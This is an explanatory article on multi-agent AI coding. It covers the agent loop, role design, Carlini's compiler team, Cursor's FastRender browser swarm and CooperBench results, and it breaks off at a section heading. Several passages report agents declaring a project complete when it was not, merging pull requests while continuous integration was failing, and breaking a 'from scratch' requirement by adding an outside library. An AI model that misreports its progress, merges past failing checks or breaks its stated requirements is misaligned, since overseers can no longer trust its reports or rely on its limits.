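# Teams of AI coding agents: roles, reviewers and why large swarms build the wrong thing

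## What a team of coding agents is

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, editing code and running commands, until it judges its task done. Without the tools, the model could only take in and produce text. A team of coding agents is two or more of them working on the same codebase, which is the source code of a program. The smallest team is a pair in which one agent writes code and the other looks for faults. The largest teams are swarms, in which tens to thousands of agents change one codebase at the same time and no human checks individual changes. Much of the evidence about swarms comes from companies that sell coding agents, so it matters who ran each experiment and who, if anyone, checked it.

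### One agent and a small bug

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of €50 or more, but still charges for delivery when a customer spends exactly €50. A developer describes the bug to a coding agent in one line. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other coding agents use the same basic loop.

The software around the model first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a note on the folder in use and the developer's complaint. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. It first requests a search of the project for the word "delivery". The software runs the search, appends the output to the prompt and sends it all back to the model. The model then requests a file of pricing rules, where one line waives the charge when the total is greater than 50. It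 requests an edit to change this to "greater than or equal to", and then a run of the project's tests. One test fails because the invoice page has its own copy of the rule, so the two pages now show different amounts owed. After a second edit, all the tests pass, and the model reports that the bug is gone. The loop stops because this message contains no tool call.

Nothing in the loop checks that the bug is gone. The developer has the model's report and the test results, and software can pass its tests and still be wrong.

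Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It starts agents, gives them prompts and tools, and, in a team, passes work between them. It is ordinary code and can be very short.

A model's context is the text it has available when it acts. In the example, the complaint, the search results, the files, the test output and the model's own earlier requests all go back to the model at every step. Each model has a maximum context size, called the context window, measured in tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word). If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth call sends about 100,000, and the hundred calls together send about five million. Bolin acknowledges that the total amount sent grows with the square of the conversation's length, though caching lets the provider reuse its computation for the unchanged beginning of each prompt. When the conversation passes a set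 threshold, Codex compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter substitute, then continues.

Walden Yan of Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, reports in *Multi-Agents* (2026) that models make worse decisions as their contexts grow, even before the context window is full. Engineers call this context rot. An agent that has spent hours reading files, running commands and fixing errors may miss an important detail in its context. Yan thinks this happens because a long context overstretches the model's limited number of attention heads, the components that relate one part of a text to another.

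### The repository and its tests

Programmers keep a project in a repository, a folder that holds its files and the history of every change. A commit is one saved set of changes, of any size. A branch is a separate line of commits where someone can work without affecting the main version, and merging adds the branch's changes to that version. If two branches have changed the same lines in different ways, git, the program that usually keeps the history, reports a merge conflict, which a person or an agent has to resolve. On platforms such as GitHub, a developer usually proposes a merge by opening a pull request, a page where others can see the changed lines, comment on them and approve them.

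A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Continuous integration is a service that builds the project and runs the tests whenever someone submits a change. The €50 repair would typically be one commit on a branch and one pull request. Continuous integration would run the suite again, and a developer would read the few changed lines before merging them.

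Agents in a team mostly do not share a context. They combine their work through a shared repository, and an experiment from early 2026 shows that a team needs little else. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes the experiment, run by Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells the coding agent Claude Code. Carlini had sixteen agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Each agent worked on its own copy of the repository and pushed finished changes to the shared one. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents resolved them without help. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added continuous integration to block commits that broke working code. By his account, the team produced about 100,000 lines in two weeks for just under $20,000, and the compiler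 could build a working Linux kernel.

### Four reasons for a second agent

The simplest reason to use a team is that several agents can divide a list of tasks and work in parallel, whereas a single session does one thing at a time. In *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*, Kumari gives an everyday example in which one agent fixes a bug while another builds a feature and a third checks existing code. A team for this purpose needs several agents that all write code, and work that can be split into independent pieces. Carlini's agents had such work while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different test. Extra agents stopped helping once only a single large task remained.

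A team meant to keep contexts small works differently. The main agent can send a helper to read forty files and report back in a paragraph, so the files never enter the main agent's context. *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper*, a look back at 2025, describes products that worked this way by the end of that year. Typically, one sub-agent started tasks and tracked progress while others wrote code, each with its own context window. The helpers don't have to run at the same time. Carlini's sixteen agents got through nearly 2,000 sessions, or about 125 fresh contexts each, and one agent that restarted between tasks would have had much of the same benefit. But every new session began with no knowledge of the project and took a while to learn its layout, so Carlini told the agents to keep extensive notes and progress files for the next session.

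A team built for specialisation has members that differ in their instructions, tools or underlying model, so adding another copy of the same agent with the same instructions doesn't make it more specialised. Carlini had one agent merge duplicate code and another work on the compiler's speed. The project was written in Rust, and a third agent criticised its design as an experienced Rust programmer might. Cognition tried mixing models. It let a small, fast model consult a larger, more expensive one, but Yan admits that the first attempt fell short because the small model was poor at choosing when to consult the larger one. Pairing strong models from different companies worked better, since some are better at debugging and others at writing tests. Yan gives no measurements for either result.

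Checking requires the smallest team, since two agents are enough: a coder and a reviewer. The reviewer doesn't need permission to change anything, but it does need some independence from the coder. Designers often provide this by withholding the coder's conversation, so that the reviewer starts with what engineers call a clean context.

The four reasons can conflict. Working in parallel means more agents write code, but checking is simplest when only one does. The number of agents therefore means little unless you know which benefit you want from them.

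### Three arrangements under one name

People use "multi-agent" for arrangements with quite different risks. The useful question about each is which agents may change the code.

In the most limited kind of team, one agent edits the code and the others only read. They search the codebase or the web and report to the editing agent. Yan thinks most multi-agent systems work this way and that the helpers are more like tool calls than colleagues. A bad report may mislead the editing agent, but a helper cannot damage the repository directly.

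A coder and a reviewer work together more closely. The coder submits a change, the reviewer lists faults, the coder fixes some and rejects others, and the cycle repeats. Cognition now runs Devin and its companion Devin Review this way before a human opens the pull request. Most such pairs follow the single-writer rule, under which only one agent changes the code while others search, advise or review. In some designs the reviewer also rewrites the code, so the two agents take turns writing.

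Problems can arise when many agents write code at once, because every edit involves small, unstated decisions. One agent working on the shop might store prices in cents while another assumes euros. Yan argues that such choices conflict when agents write in parallel, and he dismisses unstructured swarms as "mostly a distraction". He is also arguing for what his company sells, since Cognition's product for bigger jobs has a manager agent that splits the work among others. Carlini's agents had no manager and still produced a working compiler. Yan responds that demonstrations like this have a simple, checkable criterion of success, which most real software lacks. His point is fair for compilers, which already have good test suites, but it leaves open how well a swarm does on software whose purpose is harder to specify.

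### Size and supervision

How closely a person supervises a team of agents is independent of the team's size. With one agent or fifty, the person can step in before each command, before each change reaches the main version, or only when the whole job is over.

TechTarget's *Software development in 2026* describes one closely supervised agent. The writer asked an agent from Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, to make a chart of the Premier League's top scorers, but to write a requirements document for approval first. The agent read the repository and the data provider's documentation, drafted the document and waited. After the writer approved it, the agent wrote the program in under a minute.

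Carlini removed the pauses with a script of a few lines that started a new session as soon as the last one ended, and an option that switched off requests for permission. Each copy of the script ran one agent without human supervision, and he ran sixteen copies as a team. He put most of his own effort into the tests and other feedback that had to stand in for a human. The result left him uneasy. He used to break into software as a security tester, and he worries about programmers deploying code they have never personally verified.

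A person can supervise a larger team as closely as a single agent by reading every pull request. Since February 2026, GitHub has let paying customers assign several agents to one task, including agents from rival companies. Help Net Security's *GitHub enables multi-agent AI coding inside repository workflows* (2026) describes developers comparing the agents' outputs and reviewing the changes as they would a teammate's.

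Reading the agents' work takes time. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of the Rochester Institute of Technology sorted 25,264 agent-written pull requests from May to July 2025 by who had handled them. According to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026), a single developer reviewed, corrected and merged the agent's work in 78.9% of cases. Even in small projects with more than 30 such pull requests, most went through one person. The data are over a year old, and the median project had only one or two agent pull requests during those months. Still, they suggest how a growing team can end up poorly supervised without anyone deciding it should, as more agents are added but the work still goes to one reviewer.

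### How common teams are in late 2026

Working with a coding agent is now ordinary. JetBrains, which sells programming tools and its own agents, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% use agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. On average, these developers attributed about 47% of their code entirely to agents, according to JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). That figure is rough because developers reported their own shares in broad bands, and the averages for agent-written, assisted and manual code add up to 112%.

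According to GitHub's own records, more than 40% of pull requests on the platform in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. Xataka's *GitHub ha tenido que hacer algo a gran escala* (2026) notes that the count covers only drafts GitHub could detect.

None of this distinguishes one agent from several. The best available figures for teams come from Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a late-April survey of about 1,100 people by the question-and-answer site for programmers. In it, 69% reported using a single agent, 17% several specialised agents and 16% several overlapping or coordinated ones. Only 59% of respondents used agents at work, so these percentages must be of agent users, which would put the last group at roughly 9% of all respondents. Stack Overflow did not ask which agents could change code, so one coding agent with two search helpers may count as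 a team. Some 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot.

The April figure is probably too low by now. Activity on GitHub jumped around June, and @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* links the timing to better models and to the arrival of agents that work for days and direct specialised agents of their own. Only the timing supports that link, and it doesn't show how many teams exist. For swarms, the only evidence is the impressions of practitioners. In April, Yan wrote that most ideas for agents writing in parallel still saw no meaningful adoption.

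## How roles are divided among agents

An agent's role consists of what it sees, what it may change and whom it reports to. A typical reviewer has a clean context and no permission to edit, and it reports to a coder. The harness creates that role through the material and permissions it gives the agent at the start.

A job title in a prompt does much less to separate agents' roles than a difference in what they can see and do. Suppose the developer from the online shop starts two copies of one model and tells the first that it is a senior architect and the second that it is a junior programmer. If both get the same files, tools and complaint about delivery charges, they have the same role, and the titles may change little except the copies' tone. If the developer instead stops one copy from editing and shows it only the other's finished change, they have different roles even without titles.

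A prompt can also restrict an agent, for example by telling it never to edit code. Unlike a restriction in the harness, this works only as long as the model follows the instruction.

### Companies of agents in 2023

Early teams of coding agents copied the structure of a software company. In MetaGPT, which Sirui Hong and colleagues published in 2023, a product manager turned the user's short request into a requirements document. An architect turned this document into a list of files, data structures and interfaces, and a project manager divided the work into tasks. An engineer wrote the code and a quality engineer tested it. The agents posted their documents to a shared pool, and each role received only the kinds of document it subscribed to.

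ChatDev, which Chen Qian and colleagues published the same year, split the work into conversations between two agents. One gave instructions and the other carried them out until they agreed on a result. Agents playing the chief executive and chief technology officer chose the programming language. Later, a programmer took instructions first from a reviewer who read the code and then from a tester who ran it. The next pair received the result but not the whole conversation.

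Both systems had real roles, even though the titles look like play-acting, because they limited what each agent saw and fixed who received its work. Their weakness was the fixed order, which left an engineer with no good way to send back an architect's design that turned out to be unworkable. This mattered less for small programs, and ChatDev's first paper reported that the system finished one in under seven minutes for less than a dollar.

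Cursor's browser project, which began two years later, kept the limited views and written handoffs but named its agents after functions instead of company job titles. It tried something close to a 2023 pipeline before eventually giving up the fixed order.

### Equal agents and a shared file

Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, started the browser as a side project in November 2025. A browser is a very large program, but public standards specify most of what it should do, and anyone can see whether a page looks right. As Lin recounts in *Towards self-driving codebases* (February 2026), he first asked a single agent running Claude Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan and kept telling it to continue. The agent wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of the overall project and often declared success far too early.

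Lin then had the agent split the plan into tasks that could run in parallel, and he started an agent for each by hand. The agents produced more, but the results were hardly better, because the agents could neither communicate nor give feedback on the project as a whole. Once the harness ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and later GPT-5.2, it could produce a simple browser without JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. A complete browser would have taken one agent far too long. Cursor adopted the project as research, and Lin tried to learn whether ten times the computing power would produce ten times the useful work.

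Lin's first design was a flat team, in which agents have equal standing and choose their own tasks. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, picked a task and recorded its choice. To prevent two agents from claiming the same task, Lin used a lock, a marker that only one agent may hold at a time. Only the agent holding it may change the file.

Some agents held the lock for too long or never released it, and some crashed while holding it. Others changed the file without taking the lock, so it must have been a convention that the harness didn't enforce. More prompting didn't help. Even when every agent followed the rules, most of them spent their time waiting, and twenty agents slowed to the output of one to three. Lin gave them a tool for waiting on a particular agent's work, but they rarely used it.

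He next tried optimistic concurrency control, in which any agent may read the file but a write fails if the file has changed since the agent last read it. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the January post that announced the browser, describes this as simpler and more robust. It removed much of the waiting but not the confusion. The deeper problem was that agents still picked small, safe changes and avoided the hard ones, because no agent was responsible for the browser as a whole. They worked for long periods without making progress.

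Lin blames the lack of hierarchy, which is a reasonable explanation for a browser, but flat teams don't always fail this way. Carlini's compiler team also had no orchestrator, yet its failing tests supplied small, well-defined tasks.

### Planner, executor, workers and judge

Cursor's next design gave agents separate roles. A planner wrote down the approach and deliverables for an executor, which was solely responsible for carrying out the whole plan and created tasks for workers. When the executor finished, a judge that had taken no part in the work decided whether the goal had been reached or the system should run another round.

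This solved many of the coordination problems. Workers no longer had to negotiate over tasks, and they could concentrate on one thing while the executor handled the rest. But the design had the same weakness as the 2023 pipelines. A round could not finish until its slowest worker did, and because the planner planned everything at the start, the system adapted badly to what the workers discovered. Some agents went in a counterproductive direction and could not correct themselves until the next round.

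Lin found such faults by logging every message, action and command, then searching the logs with Cursor's own product. Serious faults tended to repeat across many agents, which made them easier to spot. In one case, many agents were running the same git command at once and interfering with each other.

### One executor with nine jobs

To loosen the structure, Cursor removed the planner and let the executor plan as it worked. The executor no longer had to write a plan for another agent, stick to a plan, or wait for all the workers to finish before creating new tasks. Cursor also removed the judge, because Lin wanted a simpler system and thought agents had proved reasonably good at following instructions to completion.

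An executor that runs for days can drift from its goal. To counter this, Lin had agents rewrite their notes frequently instead of adding to the end, and automatically summarise their contexts when they reached the limit. Lin also used the prompts to remind agents to reflect on their goal, and to encourage them to question assumptions and change course.

The executor nevertheless began to behave strangely. It paused at random, stopped running agents, or did the work itself. It created only a few narrow tasks and failed to merge the workers' changes properly. It also announced that the project was complete when it wasn't, an error the judge had been there to catch.

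Lin concluded that Cursor had given one agent, the executor, too many jobs: planning, exploring, researching, creating tasks, checking on workers, reviewing code, editing, merging and deciding when to stop. It could see and change everything, and no other agent had authority over it.

### Planners that create planners

The design that Cursor kept has only planners and workers. A root planner receives the user's full instructions, examines the state of the code and creates specific tasks. It writes no code and isn't told which worker takes each task. If its scope is too wide, it creates subplanners and makes each one responsible for one part. A subplanner can divide its part in the same way.

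A worker carries out one task in its own copy of the repository, without talking to other workers. When it is done, it writes a handoff, a report on what it did and any concerns, surprises or departures from the task. The harness delivers the handoff as a new message to the planner that requested the task, so even a planner that considered its work finished can look at the latest code and create more tasks. The 2023 pipelines and Cursor's earlier pipeline had no such way to report problems.

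| Role | What it sees | What it may change | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root planner | The user's instructions, the current code and incoming handoffs | The tasks, but no code | The user, who can only stop the run |
| Subplanner | One slice of the goal, the current code and incoming handoffs | The tasks in its slice, but no code | The planner that created it |
| Worker | One task and its own copy of the repository | Code | The planner that requested the task |

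In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), Simon Willison, an independent programmer and blogger, describes an interview in which Lin gave a live demonstration of the part of the swarm that worked on CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. After almost 46 hours, it had nine planners, 111 tasks in progress and 232 finished. Cursor split the browser into several streams of work and ran each on its own large machine, which could hold about 300 agents. At the peak, about 2,000 agents were running at once.

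These roles still depended heavily on prompts, which Lin thought in January mattered more than the harness or the models. He wrote that a prompt should leave out information the model already has and supply what it lacks, such as how to work with other agents or run the project's tests. By that reasoning, telling a model that it is an expert engineer is of little use. He also reported that prohibitions like "no partial implementations" worked better than reminders to finish things. When he asked a planner for many tasks, it produced only a few, so he asked for 20 to 100 and got much more ambitious behaviour. He doesn't publish measurements for any of this.

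Lin's two accounts don't quite agree on the order of events. In his February account, the judge was gone before the recursive planners were added, but in his January post, subplanners and a judge work in the same system. The January post also lists waking planners when their tasks finish as future work, which the February design does through its handoffs. The browser that Cursor released in January may therefore come from a version between the two designs, so its faults are uncertain evidence about the final design.

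### No gate and a steady rate of errors

Cursor had also tried an integrator, an agent that every worker's changes had to go through before reaching the shared version. It was meant to check quality with the whole project in view and keep hundreds of workers from merging at once. Instead, the workers had to wait for it. Changing its prompt didn't help, and Cursor removed it. In January, Lin argued that workers could already handle merge conflicts themselves. By July he had changed his mind, writing in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that workers were bad at this, and Cursor had added a neutral agent to resolve conflicts. This agent has a much narrower role than the integrator, since it acts only when two changes conflict.

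Without a gate, Cursor had to decide how correct each commit should be. At first it required every commit to be error-free. One mistyped name could stop the entire swarm, because many agents would leave their own tasks to fix it and get in each other's way. So Cursor let workers commit code with small errors, expecting other agents to fix them soon. Lin says the number of errors stayed small and roughly constant, but he gives no figure. He suggests keeping a separate branch for releases, where an agent regularly takes a snapshot of the code and repairs what is broken.

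Lin puts the peak speed at about 1,000 commits an hour and the week-long run's total at ten million tool calls. The average speed was much lower if the public repository's history is complete, since its nearly 30,000 commits would work out to about 180 an hour even if all of them came from that week. Commits are also a poor measure of progress, as the busy but unproductive flat team had shown.

Removing both the judge and the integrator also left the February design without an agent whose sole job was to check other agents' work. Planners read the handoffs, but each worker wrote its own. Cursor's later swarms brought dedicated reviewers back.

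### What the agents built

Cursor announced the browser, called FastRender, on 14 January 2026. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote on X that it "kind of works", in a post that had over 6 million views, according to Goldman (2026) in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*. Two days after the announcement, an independent programmer tried to build it, but the build stopped with 34 errors, as embedding-shapes reports in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026). None of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly, and agents had merged recent pull requests even though continuous integration was failing.

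This is roughly what to expect from a swarm that accepts a steady rate of errors and has no release branch. Lin later told Willison that the code was "like 99% compilable" (quoted in Buntz, 2026, *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor*), but a compiler won't produce a program from code that is 99% right. Still, embedding-shapes went too far in suggesting that the browser had never built. At the swarm's peak speed, 100 commits take about six minutes.

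Lin, replying as Wilson on the discussion site Hacker News, said that the harness could occasionally leave the code incomplete, that it had done so when he published, and that he had since merged a newer snapshot that built. He didn't say whether agents alone had made the repairs. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a blog post named after Lin's, reports that he followed the new instructions on 19 January and got a working browser window. Google's home page and Willison's blog were legible and mostly correct, but a large plus sign floated near Google's search button. When Lin demonstrated the browser a few days later, GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN were usable but slow. JavaScript did not run because one agent had switched it off while others worked on the engine.

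Published figures for the size of the code differ by a factor of three. Lin announced over a million lines, Cursor's chief operating officer later said 1.3 million, and Truell claimed more than three million. According to Buntz, the repository contained 3.16 million lines of Rust, including copied third-party code, test material and the agents' scratch files. The agents probably wrote between one and two million lines.

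The longest argument was over Truell's claim that the browser's rendering engine, the part that turns a page's code into a picture, was written from scratch and included a custom JavaScript engine. A Hacker News commenter, nindalf, found that the project's outside libraries included two from Servo, an open-source browser engine, and one that connects to QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine. nindalf concluded that FastRender was just Servo with extra steps. Another commenter answered that the project used Servo's code only for limited jobs, such as splitting HTML into its parts and matching style rules to elements. Lin said much the same and listed parts that the agents were writing themselves, including a JavaScript engine and most of the page layout. He agreed, though, that they could have written some of the borrowed parts too.

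The agents had chosen almost all the libraries. Lin had told them to build from scratch without saying which libraries that ruled out. One agent apparently added QuickJS to avoid waiting for others to finish the JavaScript engine, and planned to remove QuickJS later. This is sensible for an agent responsible only for its own task, but "from scratch" was a requirement on the whole browser, and an agent could easily break it while completing its own task. In a later run, Cursor listed the forbidden libraries, which Lin says fixed the problem.

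The first version, a browser without JavaScript, had an architecture that could not be extended into a full browser. Lin blames the initial specification, and he has a point, since the agents built what he asked for. But an experienced engineer would probably have asked whether JavaScript would be added later. The root planner could not ask, because Cursor's harness offers no way to give further instructions during a run, so any gaps in the specification carried over into the design. The agents also neglected speed, which Lin had taken for granted, until he added it to the instructions and imposed time limits.

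Gregory Terzian, a Servo maintainer who posts on Hacker News as polyglotfacto, found a more basic fault. A browser works through a queue of tasks, and after each one it clears a list of small follow-up jobs. In the agents' design document, animation callbacks run on their own schedule, outside the normal tasks. Terzian objects that under the HTML standard, redrawing the page is just another task, after which the browser clears the follow-up jobs as usual. The agents misread the standards even though they had copies in the repository. Buntz quotes Terzian calling the code "a tangle of spaghetti" that could never support a real web engine. Terzian doesn't oppose using agents for the job, but he wants people to set the architecture and experts to review each part. He thinks a judge agent can't replace a human who owns the code.

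Software Improvement Group, which sells code analysis, ran its own tool on the repository. Its report, *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026), gives the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which is in the lowest 5% of the systems the company sees. The company estimates that a change would take about four times as long as in a codebase that scores 4. The architecture scored 2.1, mainly because the components depend on each other too closely. The company did not test how well the browser displays pages. It describes the codebase as over 3 million lines, so its scores may partly reflect the copied libraries.

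Cursor concedes much of this. Jonas Nelle, one of its engineers, told Goldman that he wouldn't delete Chrome for the browser, and by July Lin was writing that it "fell far short of polished software". But Lin also reports that a later run split the code from one large block into many self-contained packages. The code was badly broken at the start of that run and working again after a few days, and the agents then spent far less time waiting for it to compile. Only Cursor has described this run, but if its account is right, a swarm can carry out a major redesign when its instructions call for one. It is much less clear that a swarm would see the need without being told.

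It is also unclear whether the browser needed a swarm. The publicity provoked embedding-shapes to build a smaller browser with a single agent. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that it took three days and 20,000 lines of code, used no outside Rust libraries, and displayed HTML and CSS successfully. It does less than FastRender was meant to do, but Willison was impressed. He later told the Hacker News user Imustaskforhelp that he was still waiting for concrete evidence that swarms are worthwhile.

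### Whether planning and coding need separate agents

In Cursor's final design, planners never code and workers never plan. Lin defends this split in a July post. He pictures a large job as a tree, with the goal at the root and small pieces of work at the leaves. An agent doing the whole job alone has to work on each leaf while keeping the goal and everything in between in its context. It can lose track of the goal while concentrating on a piece, or do the piece badly because it is also keeping track of the goal. Dividing the roles keeps low-level detail out of the planner's context and lets each worker use its whole context for one task.

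Lin also suspects that swarms scale well more because of this saving than because many agents work at once. If so, the same division would also help on moderately sized jobs.

The argument fits what Yan reports about context rot. The browser project also seems to support it, because the executor that did everything broke down and the planners that replaced it did not. But Cursor changed several things at once. Dividing the executor's work left less in each agent's context, and it also separated conflicting jobs. In February, Lin attributed the breakdown to the conflicting jobs, which may make an agent do badly even in a short context. The executor was also already summarising its context and rewriting its notes, which should have reduced at least some of the crowding.

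The earlier pipeline also used separate agents as planner, executor and workers, but its plan still went out of date because nothing the workers learned could change it. Handoffs solved that by putting text back into the planner's context, so a planner with more tasks receives more text. The nine CSS planners in Lin's demonstration had issued 343 tasks between them, or about 38 each. If every handoff were 1,000 tokens long, each planner would eventually receive about 38,000 tokens, whereas a single planner would receive 343,000. A planner's context therefore has to be kept clear of handoffs from other planners' workers as well as of code, and dividing the planning recursively does this.

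Cursor's later experiment with the SQLite database can't settle whether separating planning from coding helps, because it compared an old swarm with a new one and both separated them. Cursor also had two models do the job alone, but it graded those runs only informally, and Lin draws no conclusions about quality from them. A better test would give two teams the same model, budget and specification. One team would have separate planners and workers. In the other, each agent would plan and code its own part of the project and start each task with a fresh context. Carlini's compiler team was close to the second arrangement and did well, though its tests supplied much of the plan.

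The drawback of narrow contexts is that a worker shown only its own task can't tell when another part of the browser already solves the same problem, or when a convenient library breaks a rule the planner didn't mention. By July, Cursor had partly returned to sharing knowledge among agents. Every agent in the newer swarm, including the workers, starts with the index of a guide that earlier agents wrote for later ones.

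## Why agents working in parallel conflict

Two agents can break each other's work without editing the same file. Suppose one agent changes an online shop's basket to store prices in cents, while another adds a home page banner that offers free delivery when the basket total is at least 50, assuming the total is in euros. Each change works on its own branch, but after the merge, a customer with a 60-cent sticker in the basket is offered free delivery because the total is stored as 60.

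Git reports no conflict here because it detects only textual conflicts, where both branches changed the same block of lines. It doesn't run the code or record what the numbers mean.

If one agent stores prices in cents and another in euros, the conflict can affect any file that handles a price. Some conflicts show up quickly. For example, if one agent renames a function and another still calls it by its old name, most compilers will reject the combined program. A test can expose other conflicts, but only if it runs both changes together, and an agent that tests only its own work won't write that test.

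Textual conflicts can also be harmless. If two agents each add a country to the end of the same list of delivery destinations, their changes are compatible, but someone still has to combine the two lines in git. The number of merge conflicts is therefore a poor guide to how well a team's work fits together.

### The argument from unstated choices

Cognition's early case against teams was mainly that their agents make conflicting decisions. Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, imagines an agent that has to copy Flappy Bird, a phone game in which a bird flies between green pipes. The agent gives the background to one helper and the bird to another. The first helper misreads its task and produces scenery from Super Mario Bros. The second produces a bird that moves nothing like the original, and the main agent has to combine the two.

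Yan doubts that giving both helpers the original request is enough to fix this. In real use, the request usually comes out of a long conversation, and the main agent has read files and made choices before it divides the work, so he wants helpers to see the full record. Even then, the two helpers may draw in different visual styles because no one chose a style before they started.

Yan starts from the premise that every edit involves choices the instructions didn't settle, such as style or how to treat an unusual case. Agents working at the same time can't see each other's choices, because those choices don't exist until the agents make them. Some of the choices concern things the parts share, so parts built on different choices don't fit together. Yan concludes that developers should by default rule out any design in which agents act without seeing each other's relevant decisions.

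He also considered letting the agents talk things over, as two engineers would, but thought that the agents of 2025 couldn't do this much more reliably than a single agent could do the work. He had seen a similar problem in 2024, when many coding products had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model rewrite the file accordingly. The small model often got the edit wrong because the description was slightly ambiguous.

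The first premise is hard to dispute. The second depends on how long agents work before they merge, because an agent that merges every ten minutes hides its choices from the others for only ten minutes. The third is true of only some choices, since two pages of the shop can use different internal variable names forever without any customer noticing. Yan offers an invented example and no measurements, so he explains why parallel work can fail but not how often it does.

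### One writer, or one writer for each part

The simplest design Yan accepts is a single agent that works in order in one continuous context, so every edit follows from the ones before it. For jobs that outgrow the context, he suggests having a second model compress the history. Cognition had trained a small model for this, but he warns that doing it well is hard. Yan still allows helper agents to investigate. In June 2025, for example, Claude Code's helpers mostly answered questions for the main agent and never worked in parallel with it.

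By April 2026, Yan had replaced his general advice against teams with the single-writer rule. He had also made an exception to his advice to share as much context as possible, because Cognition's reviewer worked best when it shared no context with the coder.

Cognition's own manager agent stretches the rule, because it can split a migration that touches a dozen services among several child agents that all write code. Yan argues that the manager coordinates the scope of the children's work without fragmenting decisions, but the problems he describes make this sound more like a goal. Managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they had little context on, and wrote them as if the children had the same context they did. By default, children didn't pass on discoveries that their siblings needed, which Yan attributes to a lack of such situations in training. In practice, Cognition's rule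 seems to be one writer for each part of the code, and how well that works depends on how well the manager divides the code.

### How overlaps grow with the team

A simplified count shows why dividing the code matters so much more in a swarm than in a pair. Suppose that a project has N files and that each of k agents edits m of them at random. Each file that one agent edits has a chance of m/N of being among another agent's files, so two agents share m²/N files on average. Since k agents form k(k − 1)/2 pairs:

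expected overlaps = k(k − 1)/2 × m²/N

An overlap here means two agents editing the same file, so a file that three agents edit counts as three overlaps. If there are 300 files and each agent edits three, any two agents share 0.03 files on average. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, which gives an average of 5.7 overlaps. Increasing the team tenfold, to 200 agents, gives 19,900 pairs and an average of 597 overlaps, about a hundred times as many.

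Most projects have a few files that almost every change touches, such as a list of settings or a table of page addresses, so real agents overlap more often than agents that choose files at random. If all the agents edit one such file and pick their other two at random, every pair overlaps at least once, and twenty agents have about 193 overlaps instead of 5.7. Cursor's flat team was an extreme case, because every agent needed the same task file.

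A planner can prevent overlaps among twenty agents by giving each one its own files. If each agent edits three files in a 300-file project, this works for at most 100 agents. With 200 agents, there are 600 edits, an average of two per file, so some agents have to share files unless they take turns.

| Agents | Files chosen at random | One file that everyone edits | Best possible division |
|---|---|---|---|
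| 20 | 5.7 | about 193 | 0 |
| 200 | 597 | about 20,000 | 300 |

Most of these overlaps wouldn't become merge conflicts, since two agents can edit different parts of a file. Frequent merging also helps, because only agents working at the same time can collide. But the count leaves out conflicting decisions, which agents can make without sharing a file, as the basket and the banner did. Any of the 19,900 pairs of agents in a large swarm could disagree about whether to use cents or euros. Cursor calls one version of this problem "split-brain design", in which two planners unknowingly implement the same concept in different ways.

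### Pairs that do worse than one agent

The best controlled evidence on small teams comes from *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by researchers at Stanford University and the software company SAP. It has 652 tasks for pairs of agents, using 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Each task contains two features to add to the same version of a library. The researchers proved that the features are compatible by writing a joint solution that passes the tests for both. But the features overlap, and in 77.3% of the tasks the two reference solutions conflict if merged as they are. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, so that failures would come from coordination and not from the difficulty of the code.

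Each agent in a pair sees only its own feature. It works in an isolated copy of the library and can message its partner at any time, but it can't look at the partner's code. The benchmark then merges the two sets of changes. A small model cleans up trivial conflicts, such as those in formatting, and both features' tests run on the result. For comparison, a single agent receives both features.

| Model | One agent with both features | Two agents with one each |
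|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3 30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

All five models did worse in pairs. GPT-5 succeeded about 42% less often and MiniMax M2 about 61% less often, with the largest losses on tasks of medium difficulty. In a smaller trial with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Part of that fall may have come from having more features that could fail. If each added agent brought its own feature, and features succeeded independently at the per-feature rate implied by the pairs' results, three agents would have succeeded about 57% of the time and four about 47%. The actual results were clearly worse, though 46 tasks is a small sample.

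These results measure what agents lose by coordinating, but leave out most of the reasons for having a team. Two features of 52 lines fit easily into one agent's context, so the single agent lost nothing by building both. The pairs were also severely restricted because neither agent could read the other's branch or repair the merged code, while Carlini's compiler agents could do both. Stanford HAI's article *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes Hao Zhu, one of the researchers, as saying that a single model is better than two agents sharing the work. The benchmark found this for small features and isolated agents. Khatua and colleagues also contrast agents with human teams, but they assume the human advantage rather than measure it.

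### Agreeing on where but not on what

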